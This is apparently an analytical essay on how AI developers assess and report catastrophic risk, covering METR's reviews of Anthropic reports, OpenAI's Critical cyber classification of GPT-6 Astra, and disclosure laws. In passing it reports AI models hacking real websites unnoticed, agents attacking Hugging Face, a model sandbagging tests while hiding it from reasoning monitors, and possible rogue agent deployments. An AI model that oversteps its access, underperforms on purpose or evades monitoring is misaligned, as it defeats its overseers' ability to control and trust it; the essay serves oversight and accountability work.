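METR found no critical issues and three significant ones. First, it thought a model might have a bad motive without expressing it in its written reasoning, so finding no such motive there is less reassuring than Anthropic suggested. Second, it thought Opus 4 might recognise tests without any visible reasoning, and that Anthropic had overstated its ability to rule out that this had distorted its alignment tests. Third, Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of the actions a model would need to take on some of the nine routes.

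METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of experience with earlier models and because Opus 4's abilities were so limited. Anthropic relied more heavily on its alignment tests. This difference hardly mattered for Opus 4, but with a more capable model, METR's argument from limited abilities would be weaker and the dispute over the alignment tests would matter much more. Someone who read only that METR "agreed with the conclusion" would not know this.

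METR's review also describes a correction that readers couldn't have learned about from Anthropic's final report. METR had asked whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning. This matters because a model penalised for what it writes may learn to write something more acceptable without changing how it thinks. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report, making it more accurate.

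The two reviews are weaker evidence than two independent confirmations. Both teams relied mainly on evidence from Anthropic, and the internal reviewers worked there. METR had managed to interview only one employee by the time it published, and it couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing went into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

Anthropic didn't endorse every criticism of its pilot report, and said that more time and discussion could have resolved some of the disagreements. I think it was right to publish anyway, because the two sides might otherwise have negotiated a compromise that hid their disagreements. METR has since been much more critical of another Anthropic report, in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

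### From "very low" to "low"

A developer can also disagree with its own earlier report. ODNI's rule on such changes allows a short explanation, as long as it makes clear which new information or reasoning led to the change.

Anthropic has rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models several times.

| Date | Document | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Pilot report on Opus 4 | Very low but not negligible |
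| February 2026 | Risk report | Very low |
| July 2026 | System card for Opus 5 | Very low, but higher than before Claude Mythos Preview |
| August 2026 | Risk report | Low |
| September 2026 | System card for Opus 5.5 | Low |

Anthropic raised the rating on 14 August, more than five weeks before it published the Opus 5.5 system card. Readers who compare that card with the Opus 5 card might therefore mistake the higher rating for evidence that Opus 5.5 is more dangerous. The Opus 5.5 card only cites the August report, so readers have to look there for the reasons.

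Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. These probably include three cases in which its models hacked real websites during a test. According to thezvi, Anthropic noticed these cases only in a large retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI. According to Anadolu Agency, it disclosed them on 30 July, six days after the Opus 5 card.

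Thezvi also reports that the claims in Anthropic's August argument pointed to a "very low" risk, but that Anthropic chose "low" out of caution because it had become less certain. The two explanations are compatible. A company that discovers its monitoring missed real break-ins should trust its other reassuring evidence less, and doubt about an analysis should raise a very small risk estimate.

The July and August ratings describe largely the same danger, misalignment in high-stakes settings, at nearly the same moment. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* says the August report covers the period to 15 July, nine days before the Opus 5 card. Most of the change between the ratings therefore probably came from what Anthropic knew or how cautious it was, not from how its models behaved.

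The ratings measure somewhat different things, though. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic mainly asked whether the new model added to a risk it had already assessed. In August, it assessed all its models from scratch, including Model 2, an unreleased model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. It also used a detailed new definition of misalignment. Readers can't tell how much of the increase came from the incidents and how much from Model 2.

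The terms used to rate risk are also less precise than they look. On 25 June, Anthropic (2026) corrected its card for Mythos 5 because the executive summary called the alignment risk "low" and a later section called it "very low". METR's review of the pilot report made the same mistake, with "low" in the summary and "very low" in the conclusions. If careful writers can mix up the two ratings in a single document, a one-step difference between them shouldn't carry much weight. An unchanged rating also doesn't necessarily mean that the risk is unchanged. In July, Anthropic said the risk was higher than it had been before Mythos Preview but still called it "very low".

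If the press accounts are right, Anthropic could have explained the change in the Opus 5.5 card in four sentences:

> In July we called this risk very low. We raised the rating to low in August, after we found that earlier models had hacked real websites during a test. Our monitoring had missed the hacking, so we are less sure that it would catch something worse. The rating covers all our models, and Opus 5.5 did not cause the change.

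A changed rating sometimes means the earlier report was wrong when it came out. In August 2026, Anthropic became less reassuring about known biological and chemical weapons. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, calls this a "quiet retroactive downgrade" that followed the disclosure of an eleven-month gap in the company's filters. According to The Next Web, contractors had 133 million exchanges with the bioweapon filters off during those months. A developer that finds a mistake like this should name the earlier reports it affects, because people may have relied on them.

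### Whether alternatives bury the message

An executive who has to decide on a release this week may not want five explanations for every score. A report with 30 tests would need 150 explanations, and Anthropic's August report is already 186 pages long. A developer could also use alternative explanations to hide bad news, by giving so many reasons to doubt an alarming result that nobody acts on it.

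ODNI's standards partly answer this objection, because they put the main message first and cover only plausible alternatives. A developer can go further and put an alternative on the first page only if it would change the conclusion. In the protein trial, refusal and software faults could go in an appendix, while poor elicitation belongs at the front:

> We judge that Opus 5 is less useful than Mythos 5 for open-ended biological research. Our main reason for doubt is that we left Opus 5 unsupervised, and a team that stepped in might have got much better results.

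This gives the executive one more sentence to read, and makes it easy for her to ask what a supervised trial would cost and whether there is time to run one.

A developer can also list an alternative and then ignore it. thezvi complains that Anthropic does this in the August report, several times conceding a version of an objection without changing its conclusion. The developer should therefore say roughly how likely each important alternative is and what would follow if it were true. If Anthropic thought there was a 40% chance that better supervision would have rescued the protein trial, it could still judge Opus 5 the weaker model, but not very confidently.

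## Linking findings to the deployment decision

An executive can read a careful account of tests, doubts and rival explanations and still not know whether to release the model. ICD 203 requires analysts to show why their findings matter to the customer. A report on dangerous capabilities has *decision relevance* if it states which choice it informs, what finding would change that choice, and how long the conclusion holds.

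The developer in the virology example could write:

> This report informs the decision whether to release the model to the public in March with its biology filters on. Without refusal training, the model troubleshoots as well as a virologist, so our conclusion depends on the filters. We estimate that, over the first year, release would add a 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack that kills more than 1,000 people. We would withdraw this estimate if outside testers got past the filters within a week. The estimate holds for six months, or until we let customers fine-tune the model.

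The time limit exists because a model's abilities can change after release. The AI Security Institute lists changes that may call for new tests, such as new tools, longer inputs, access to fine-tuning, and outsiders finding ways around the safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and on 29 September it added an appendix to the model's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. A judgement about a model used for an hour at a time doesn't automatically cover an agent that runs continuously.

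A report also needs a fixed point of comparison. *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations* (Wei, 2025), a talk about RAND's work for policymakers, warned that small increases in capability from one model to the next add up. If a developer releases ten models in a row, each 10% riskier than the one before, the last is about 2.6 times as risky as the model that preceded the first, even though each of the ten reports could truthfully call the change small. Wei recommended tying results to a concrete account of the risk and to thresholds, and saying what the reader can do about them.

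### The break-even probability

Let B be the benefit of releasing a model now instead of waiting, L the loss if the release leads to a catastrophe, and p the probability that it does. The expected loss is p × L, so releasing now makes sense only if

p × L < B

The break-even probability is therefore

p* = B / L

Suppose that B is 1 and L is 500, in whatever unit the decision-makers accept for both. Then p* is 1/500, or 0.2%.

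| Probability of catastrophe | Expected loss | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.05 | Release |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | Release |
| 0.2% | 1 | Either |
| 1% | 5 | Wait |

Many people would call all four probabilities "very low", so a report that uses only this phrase doesn't settle whether to deploy, however good its tests were. The official scales don't help either, since the lowest band in ICD 203 starts at 1%, five times the break-even point.

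The estimate can be useful without being precise. A range from 0.01% to 0.1% spans a factor of ten, but all of it lies below 0.2%, so the executive can release the model. A range from 0.15% to 0.3% spans only a factor of two, but it includes 0.2%, so the executive can't decide from it alone.

The developer can use the same arithmetic to decide whether another test is worth the delay. Suppose it thinks the probability is equally likely to be 0.05% or 0.45%. The average is 0.25%, so the expected loss is 1.25 and the developer should wait. Now suppose a further test would reveal which figure is right, at a cost of 0.1. Half the time the developer would learn that it can release, for a net gain of 0.75. Otherwise it would wait and gain nothing. The test is therefore worth 0.375 on average, well above its cost. A test would have no value for this decision if no possible result could move the estimate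 across the break-even point, though it might still be good science.

Executives usually have more than two options. Suppose full release has a benefit of 1 and a 0.3% risk of a harm of 500. Its expected value is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, compared with waiting. Releasing only to vetted customers might have a benefit of 0.6 and a 0.05% risk of the same harm, for an expected value of 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.35. An executive whose report estimates the risk only for full release would wait, although restricted release is better. The report should therefore estimate the risk separately for each option the company is seriously considering.

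Nobody knows B or L, and if L were 5,000 instead of 500, the break-even probability would fall to 0.02%. This uncertainty is a good reason to publish the assumptions, because people who disagree about release can then find out whether they disagree about the model or about how bad an epidemic would be. The formula also treats a small chance of a huge loss as equivalent to a certain small loss, and ignores whether the people at risk agreed to the risk. Someone who rejects either assumption should require a probability lower than p*.

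Rival models also complicate the choice of what p should include. If a rival already sells an equally capable model, an attacker could use that one, so a new release adds less risk. But every developer can make this argument about every other developer. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) partly avoids this problem in biology by measuring help to novices against the tools available in 2021, so the release of later models doesn't reduce the measured help. However, that measures how dangerous a capability is, and an executive still needs to know how much risk this particular release would add.

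### Classification as a precaution

When tests can't show whether a model has a dangerous capability, the developer can classify the model *as a precaution*, which means applying the safeguards for that capability without claiming that the model has it.

Suppose that releasing a model with a dangerous capability and no safeguards would cost, on average, 20 times as much as the safeguards. The developer should then add the safeguards if it thinks there is more than a 5% chance that the model has the capability. Even a developer that is 80% sure its model lacks the capability should therefore add them. Its report can consistently say "we think the model probably lacks this capability" and "we will treat it as if it had it", as long as readers can tell that the first is a judgement about the model and the second is a decision.

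OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) links its biology findings to the deployment decision, though not consistently. OpenAI ran four tests related to its "High" threshold, which concerns helping novices make known biological or chemical weapons. Astra refused many questions, so OpenAI counted each refusal as a correct answer to get a cautious upper estimate of its capability.

| Test | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct | OpenAI's indicative threshold |
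|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA, open questions | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Astra passed three of the four thresholds, one of them only because of the refusals. OpenAI thinks two of the three tests Astra passed may no longer distinguish between strong models. It concluded that Astra should "precautionarily" count as High, and that laboratory trials might change this. This states the precaution clearly, but the summary at the start of the same chapter says OpenAI "determined" that Astra reaches the High level. A reader of the summary would think OpenAI had established the capability.

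Assuming as a precaution that a model has a dangerous capability has drawbacks beyond the burden of the safeguards. A developer could write "we cannot rule it out" about almost any strong model, and readers would soon learn nothing from the phrase. A developer that already treats its model as dangerous also has less reason to find out whether it is. The report should therefore give a rough probability that the model has the capability and name the test that would settle the question.

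### GPT-6 Astra, from "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI's framework has a higher threshold called "Critical". In cybersecurity, a model reaches it if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. (A hardened system has extra defences against intruders.) If a model is Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

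On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. OpenAI had concluded this the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion. The announcement gave no scores. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all uses of Astra as an agent, including in training.

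This was a reasonable way to act on preliminary evidence, because a pause is easy to reverse, unlike the theft or escape of a model. But OpenAI didn't say how likely it thought the Critical level was, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it was mildly worried or almost certain.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed on 18 August, while the classification was still undecided. By then, OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks after its agents attacked the Hugging Face platform, and its largest planned training run was on hold. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Neither August statement says whether the new controls amounted to the Critical standard that the framework requires OpenAI to specify. Readers therefore couldn't check whether the work that continued followed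 the company's own rules.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named Astra the company's first Critical model, and OpenAI released the model two days later. The reasoning from this classification to the decision to release has several steps, and OpenAI's documents don't always separate them.

| Step | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Astra broke into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system using flaws nobody knew about |
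| Judgement about capability | Astra meets the Critical threshold |
| Policy | A Critical model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, even during development |
| Judgement about safeguards | Astra's safeguards do this |
| Decision | Release Astra, with tighter limits on its most advanced hacking abilities |

Some of the evidence of capability is strong. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test that uses known flaws, but OpenAI suspected that some of this score came from memory. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then used a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws while taking it.

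In the browser trial, OpenAI's experts supervised Astra but could not give it ideas. Astra succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. The attack on the operating system took up to 12 hours.

The outside evidence is less clear. Irregular, a security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra succeeded against browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw "no successful attacks on fully hardened targets", and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

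On a strict reading, the published evidence about a browser and an operating system doesn't establish "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI's and Irregular's results may differ because the two meant different things by "hardened", or because OpenAI got more out of the model by letting up to 64 copies work together. The card doesn't explain the difference, and *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI's short summary for release day, doesn't mention Irregular's result.

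OpenAI was probably right to choose the higher classification anyway, since classifying a model too high mainly wastes money and time. It would have been clearer to write that Astra probably meets the threshold, that one outside test suggests it doesn't, and that OpenAI would apply the Critical safeguards in either case.

The judgement that the safeguards are sufficient needs stronger evidence, because the harm could occur if that judgement is wrong. Some results are encouraging. Without its external filters, Astra refused 91.5% of hacking requests designed to get around its training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four outside companies tested the full set of safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. In a test based on the Hugging Face attack, Astra never tried to break into the surrounding systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of cases.

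Other results are worrying. OpenAI relies partly on monitors that read the model's written reasoning, and Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes there. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on tests and hide that it was doing so, the monitors mostly failed to detect this. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch such behaviour, though it had to instruct Astra to behave this way. This also matters for other classifications, such as biology, where OpenAI relied on low scores to conclude that Astra was not Critical.

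Someone has to weigh these results against each other, and the phrase "sufficiently minimize" doesn't specify how. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This gives a rough idea of L, but OpenAI doesn't state what probability of such harm it would accept, its own estimate of p, or which test result would have stopped the release. An outsider who thinks the release was a mistake therefore can't tell whether OpenAI estimated the risk to be lower than they do or was willing to accept more risk.

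Readers need the reasoning behind each release as well as the rating, because models with the same rating can be released differently. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber that rating in November and released it only to a small group of vetted customers. Astra, an earlier model with the same rating, went to the general public with its advanced hacking abilities restricted. Both choices may be right, since GPT-6 Cyber is built for attacking software and Astra isn't.

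### Who should assess and who should decide

ICD 203 forbids analysts from shaping their assessments to promote a policy. An analyst may write that an invasion would probably fail and explain what could change that, but she shouldn't tell the president whether to invade. If she wants a particular decision, she may start to choose evidence that supports it, and readers who want a different one will stop trusting her.

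A report can discuss options without recommending one. For example, "With the filters, we estimate a risk of 0.05%, and without them 0.3%" is analysis, whereas "We should release the model with the filters" is a recommendation. Wei's advice brings evaluators close to making recommendations, because he suggests testing capabilities that would prompt policymakers to act. An evaluator who chooses tests this way will write relevant reports, but she should also say which capabilities she tested and found harmless, so that policymakers don't see only the alarming results.

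AI developers both advise on deployment and make the decision. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the group can recommend approval, further tests or stronger protections, and that the company's leadership makes the final decision. A board committee oversees these decisions. The advisers and decision-makers are therefore partly separate, but they all belong to the same organisation.

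There are good arguments for letting the developer both assess a model and decide whether to deploy it. The developer knows how it trained the model and can test versions that would be dangerous to share. It can also act quickly. OpenAI announced restrictions on Astra the day after it concluded that it couldn't rule out the Critical level, whereas an outside body might have spent weeks negotiating access. And a company that does both can't blame a regulator's report if something goes wrong.

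The main argument against relying on the developer's judgment is that the benefits and losses fall on different people. In the earlier example, the benefit was 1 and the loss 500, so the break-even probability was 0.2%. If the developer received the whole benefit but bore only 50 of the loss, it would break even at 1/50, or 2%. At a risk of 1%, release would be worth 0.5 to the developer and −4 to everyone together. If the developer kept only half the benefit, it would still break even at 1%. Even honest staff may find the arguments for release more convincing.

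Vague rules make this worse, because the same company decides what "many hardened systems" and "sufficiently minimize" mean. It can also change the rules. In the August statement that described Astra's classification as unresolved, OpenAI said it would revise its framework. It wanted broader safeguards, and the incident at Hugging Face gave it good reason to want them. But a company that revises its framework while applying it should publish which version it used for each decision.

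Developers sometimes hold back a model despite commercial pressure. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. But the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, so readers can't tell which ones it reviews.

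Moving the whole assessment outside the company wouldn't solve the problem yet. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) argues that outside assessors could reduce conflicts of interest, but that it is still very hard to build tests that measure what they should. The AI Security Institute thought the science was too immature for independent evaluators to certify a model as safe.

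A workable compromise is to let the developer decide but keep the safety report separate from the explanation of the decision. The safety team would finish its report, including estimates for each option, before learning which option the executives prefer. The executives would then publish a short explanation of which option they chose and what risk they accepted, so readers would see if they had overruled the team. Outside evaluators, including any embedded in the company, could check the report without having to endorse the executives' explanation.

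### Time to finish, read and object

A separate analysis is of little use if executives have already announced the launch date and the analysts have to fit their work around it. The AI Security Institute estimated that even its lightest level of testing, which takes a few days to run, takes one to two weeks including quality checks and writing. At the next level, which includes some manual work by experts, the tests alone take one to two weeks.

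OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning. That was long enough for OpenAI's own experts to attack a browser and an operating system, but some outside work remained unfinished. The British institute found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. It couldn't complete its tests of Astra as an agent, and said that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis. OpenAI ran its own agent tests, but the missing outside tests concerned one of the two dangers that OpenAI had named for this release, a model that acts without permission.

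The card doesn't include the number of days the institute had. A developer should publish the dates when each evaluator got access and delivered its results, and when the executives received the full report and made their decision. It should also list the tests that nobody finished and identify which results might have changed the decision and which would only have added detail.

The public had even less time, because OpenAI classified Astra as Critical two days before the release and published the full card on release day. No outside critic could object to the details beforehand. Six days later, OpenAI expanded the card's alignment section to explain that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Anyone who decided to use Astra before then didn't have that explanation.

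Publishing everything a month earlier would also have disadvantages, because attackers would learn about the model's abilities and competitors about its launch. But a developer could publish the threat model, the thresholds and the planned tests well in advance, because these don't depend on the results. The AI Security Institute similarly aimed, in its own work, to define in advance which results would count as above a threshold.

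### What laws and codes require

Most of these standards are still voluntary, and the laws that cover AI reports specify what the reports must discuss more than how good they must be. As of December 2026, the most detailed requirements are in Europe.

The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that present a "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund et al., 2024) points out that, depending on the results, the EU's AI Office could demand more information or stronger safeguards, or even take a model off the market. Fines are also possible. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply.

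The Code's safety and security chapter calls for a Model Report, normally by the time the model goes on the market. In it, the developer must justify why the risks are acceptable, state when that justification would no longer hold, and explain how it decided to proceed. These requirements are close to the three parts of decision relevance. The developer must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and usually has to update the report on its most capable model at least every six months.

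The Code is weaker on likelihood, because it lets developers express risk in words alone. Developers send the full report to the AI Office and the public gets at most a summary, so an independent virologist can't use the samples to find mistakes.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a large developer releasing a new frontier model to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and to say how far outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require the developer to describe its elicitation, give a human baseline, state its uncertainty or consider other explanations for a low score. The invented virology developer could have published its first result of 38%, called the risk low and still met the law's requirements.

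SB 53 also allows developers to redact text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Readers therefore learn that something is missing and roughly why, but not whether it supports or undermines the conclusion, which is what they most need to know.

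The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This should discourage lying, but it may also discourage precision. A regulator could challenge "less than 1 in 10,000" if the company's own documents gave a higher figure, but would struggle to prove that "very low" was false.

New York's RAISE Act doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. It largely follows California's approach and requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Fast incident reports would help readers notice when an earlier reassurance is no longer true, but they wouldn't improve the original assessment.

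Illinois' SB 315 deals with audits, and how much an audit improves a report depends on what the auditor has to check. An auditor who only confirms that a developer followed its own policy would have to approve a developer that carefully applied a bad threshold. To catch the virology team's first mistake, the auditor would have to ask whether anyone had tested the model without its refusals.

The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. These could make it harder for executives to ignore an inconvenient finding, but they don't set standards for describing a test, separating evidence from judgement or stating how likely a catastrophe is.

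## Which standards depend on non-public information

An auditor with access to a company's records can check claims that other readers have to take on trust. Some standards depend on this access much more than others. A virologist who has only the published report can tell whether the developer separates its results from its opinions, but not whether it ran another test and didn't report it.

Each standard raises three separate questions: whether an author without inside access can meet it, whether a reader can see from the text that the author met it, and whether anyone can verify that the text is true. Suppose the virology developer writes, "We tried 40 prompts on practice questions and used the best one." Readers can see that the developer has disclosed part of its elicitation, but they can't verify that it tried 40 prompts.

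### The six standards

Inside access here means access to unreleased or unrestricted models, transcripts, logs, internal documents or staff.

| Standard | Can an author without inside access meet it? | Can a reader see that the text meets it? | Can anyone verify the content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Yes, for the author's own tests | Mostly, but missing tests leave no trace | Partly by repeating a test, otherwise only from logs |
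| Sourcing | Partly | Yes | Public facts, yes; training data and private contracts, only from inside |
| Evidence and judgement | Yes | Yes | The labels, yes; the measurements, only with the data |
| Uncertainty | Yes | Yes | Intervals, from published counts; forecasts, after the result |
| Alternatives | It can name them but rarely rule them out | Mostly, but hidden dissent leaves no trace | Mainly from inside |
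| Decision relevance | Partly | Yes | Mainly from inside, except for promises about later conduct |

**Completeness.** An outside laboratory can fully describe a test that it ran, but not one that the developer ran. A reader can use the STREAM checklist to see whether a report gives details such as the number of human experts, but the checklist covers only the tests in the report. Suppose a model is exactly at the danger threshold, so each run of a test has an even chance of scoring below it. A developer that runs the test four times and publishes only the lowest score has a 94% chance (1 − 0.5⁴) of reporting a result below the threshold, and its description of that run could still be complete and accurate. Outsiders could repeat the test on the released model if they had the questions, but the model's safeguards would interfere.

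**Sourcing.** Outsiders can find out who funded a published trial and how old its models were. They usually can't tell whether test questions were in the training data, or whether the same contractor wrote two of the tests. Journalists noticed Accenture's commercial interest in Anthropic because the two companies had announced their partnership, but they might have missed a private contract.

**Evidence and judgement.** This standard depends least on access to non-public information, because it mostly concerns how the author writes. Any author can write "we assume" before an assumption, and readers can see whether they did. Readers can't tell whether the stated assumptions are the ones that led the authors to their conclusion, since a team can write a tidy argument for a conclusion it reached some other way. They also can't tell whether a measurement is correct just because it is labelled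 "evidence".

Readers can calculate a confidence interval from three successes in ten attempts, and can score a forecast once the result is known. But if a safety team's private estimates ranged from 0.01% to 1% and the report gave "about 0.05%", only someone who had seen the estimates would know how much uncertainty the report left out.

Outsiders can suggest alternative explanations for a result but may lack the information to test them. Thezvi suggested without inside access that better supervision might have rescued Opus 5's failed protein project, but only Anthropic could read the transcripts or repeat the trial with the same early version of the model. Outsiders also can't tell whether everyone agreed with a report or its authors left out an objection.

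**Decision relevance** depends partly on non-public information. An outsider can write that the risk is higher if customers can fine-tune the model, but may not know which options the executives are considering. Readers can see whether a report names a decision and what would change it, but they would need the executives' messages or meeting minutes to verify that the executives read the report before deciding. Promises are easier to check. For example, if a developer promises to withdraw its estimate when outsiders break the filters within a week, the public can see whether it does.

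Access to non-public information matters most for judging whether elicitation was thorough, reporting was unselective and redactions were fair. The text of a report shows little about these qualities, because judging them requires a comparison with something the reader doesn't have, such as untried prompts, unpublished results or the redacted text.

An evaluator can check these standards by sampling records instead of reading all of them. If a tenth of the runs in a developer's computing logs are missing from its test records, a random sample of 30 logged runs will include at least one of the missing runs about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). But the evaluator has to draw the sample itself, from logs that the developer can't edit.

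### What a good attestation contains

STREAM says that a developer can withhold a dangerous detail from the public but show it to an independent body. The developer then publishes that body's *attestation*, a signed statement confirming that it has seen the material and describing what the material shows.

"Independent experts reviewed our elicitation and found it rigorous" would be a poor attestation. It doesn't identify the experts, what they saw or what they compared it with. For the virology test, a government institute could write something much more useful:

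> In March, two of our virologists spent six days with the developer's records of its troubleshooting test. In the computing logs, we found 212 practice runs and two runs on the real questions. We picked 30 practice runs at random and found all of them in the records. The report gives the result of the second real run (61%) but not the first (38%), in which the model refused 22 questions. The withheld prompts match the published description, and nothing in them weakens the conclusion. We did not try prompts of our own, so we cannot say whether an attacker would get a higher score. The developer paid for our work. It checked this statement for dangerous details and changed nothing.

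Readers learn from this, without seeing any prompts, that the developer left out a result and that nobody outside the company tried to elicit better performance from the model than the company had. Without that sentence, many readers would assume the virologists had confirmed that 61% was the most the model could do.

The evaluator needs to state whether the withheld material weakens the conclusion, because confirming only that a secret appendix exists tells readers almost nothing. Even with a good attestation, readers have to trust the evaluator instead of the developer, so the evaluator also needs to disclose conflicts of interest.

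### What METR learned from Anthropic's private material

METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports show what a reviewer can learn from non-public material. For the *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted 11 February text of the report and a draft of Anthropic's own internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions.

METR judged the redactions by their scope, by whether it agreed with the stated reasons for them, by whether they struck a reasonable balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's, and by whether they were material to any of METR's disagreements with the report. Anthropic had redacted five passages, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR noted that one of the four contained commercially sensitive information but no intellectual property. It thought that publishing any of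 the five would harm Anthropic somewhat without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk, although Anthropic could release part of one with little harm to itself. METR (2025) had also found the redactions in the pilot report on Opus 4 justified on balance.

Little of the redacted text changed METR's mind, but some of Anthropic's private answers mattered more. METR had worried that the training tasks might reward models for seeking power. Anthropic explained how it had scanned the tasks for this, and admitted that the scan had failed on 4% of them, which its staff had given a basic check by hand. METR then downgraded the issue from "significant" to "minor".

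Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at slipping a suspicious side task into ordinary work when told to do so. It privately told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably did worse than the published result. METR became slightly less worried about this ability, but slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed mistakes in other experiments. Someone who read only the public report would have had no reason to change their mind about either.

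METR didn't assess whether Anthropic should have included each of these private answers in its report. A favourable verdict on redactions therefore covers only text that a company wrote and then redacted.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It thought the report presented its evidence clearly enough, but found significant problems in the reasoning behind several claims. It remained uncertain whether Opus 4.6 was incapable of hiding bad goals from Anthropic's tests. In its second *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, on the revised text of 3 March, METR raised one verdict, from mostly agreeing to agreeing that Anthropic's training was relatively unlikely to produce dangerous goals.

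Some of METR's confidence came from public evidence. METR would have been less sure of the overall conclusion if people hadn't already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents.

### Secret evidence without black bars

In a separate review, METR (2026) examined the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. In that section, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. The report contained no redactions for METR to comment on, but METR noted in its updated review that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of how staff used the model.

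A report with no redactions can depend on as much non-public evidence as a heavily redacted one, because the developer can summarise the evidence instead of including it. SB 53's rule that developers must describe their redactions probably doesn't help here, since a developer that leaves the details out of its report has nothing to redact.

METR thought the survey results provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one, which a reader with only the summary could hardly have spotted. One miscounted answer matters more in a small survey than in a large one, though METR didn't suggest that this mistake alone undermined the conclusion.

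METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Reporting only that METR agreed with Anthropic would have left out METR's view that the report hadn't made its case.

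### Four companies in one report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, covers AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model and to that model's raw written reasoning. The companies also supplied private information about what these models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving.

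METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which did not need the companies' approval. The companies got a draft a week before the planned publication date, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents didn't have the means to make it highly robust against attempts to stop it, but METR expected this to change substantially in the following months. An outsider could have guessed at these conclusions from public models, but couldn't have tested them on the models the companies were actually using.

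The terms also let a company leave the project silently at any point before it approved the use of its information. If a fifth company had joined, seen an alarming draft and left, readers would not have known. The report could then have been accurate about the other four companies and still made the industry look safer than it was.

METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and some interesting supporting details were omitted without a note. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stood by its conclusions but said that future assessments should have clearer standards for what companies disclose.

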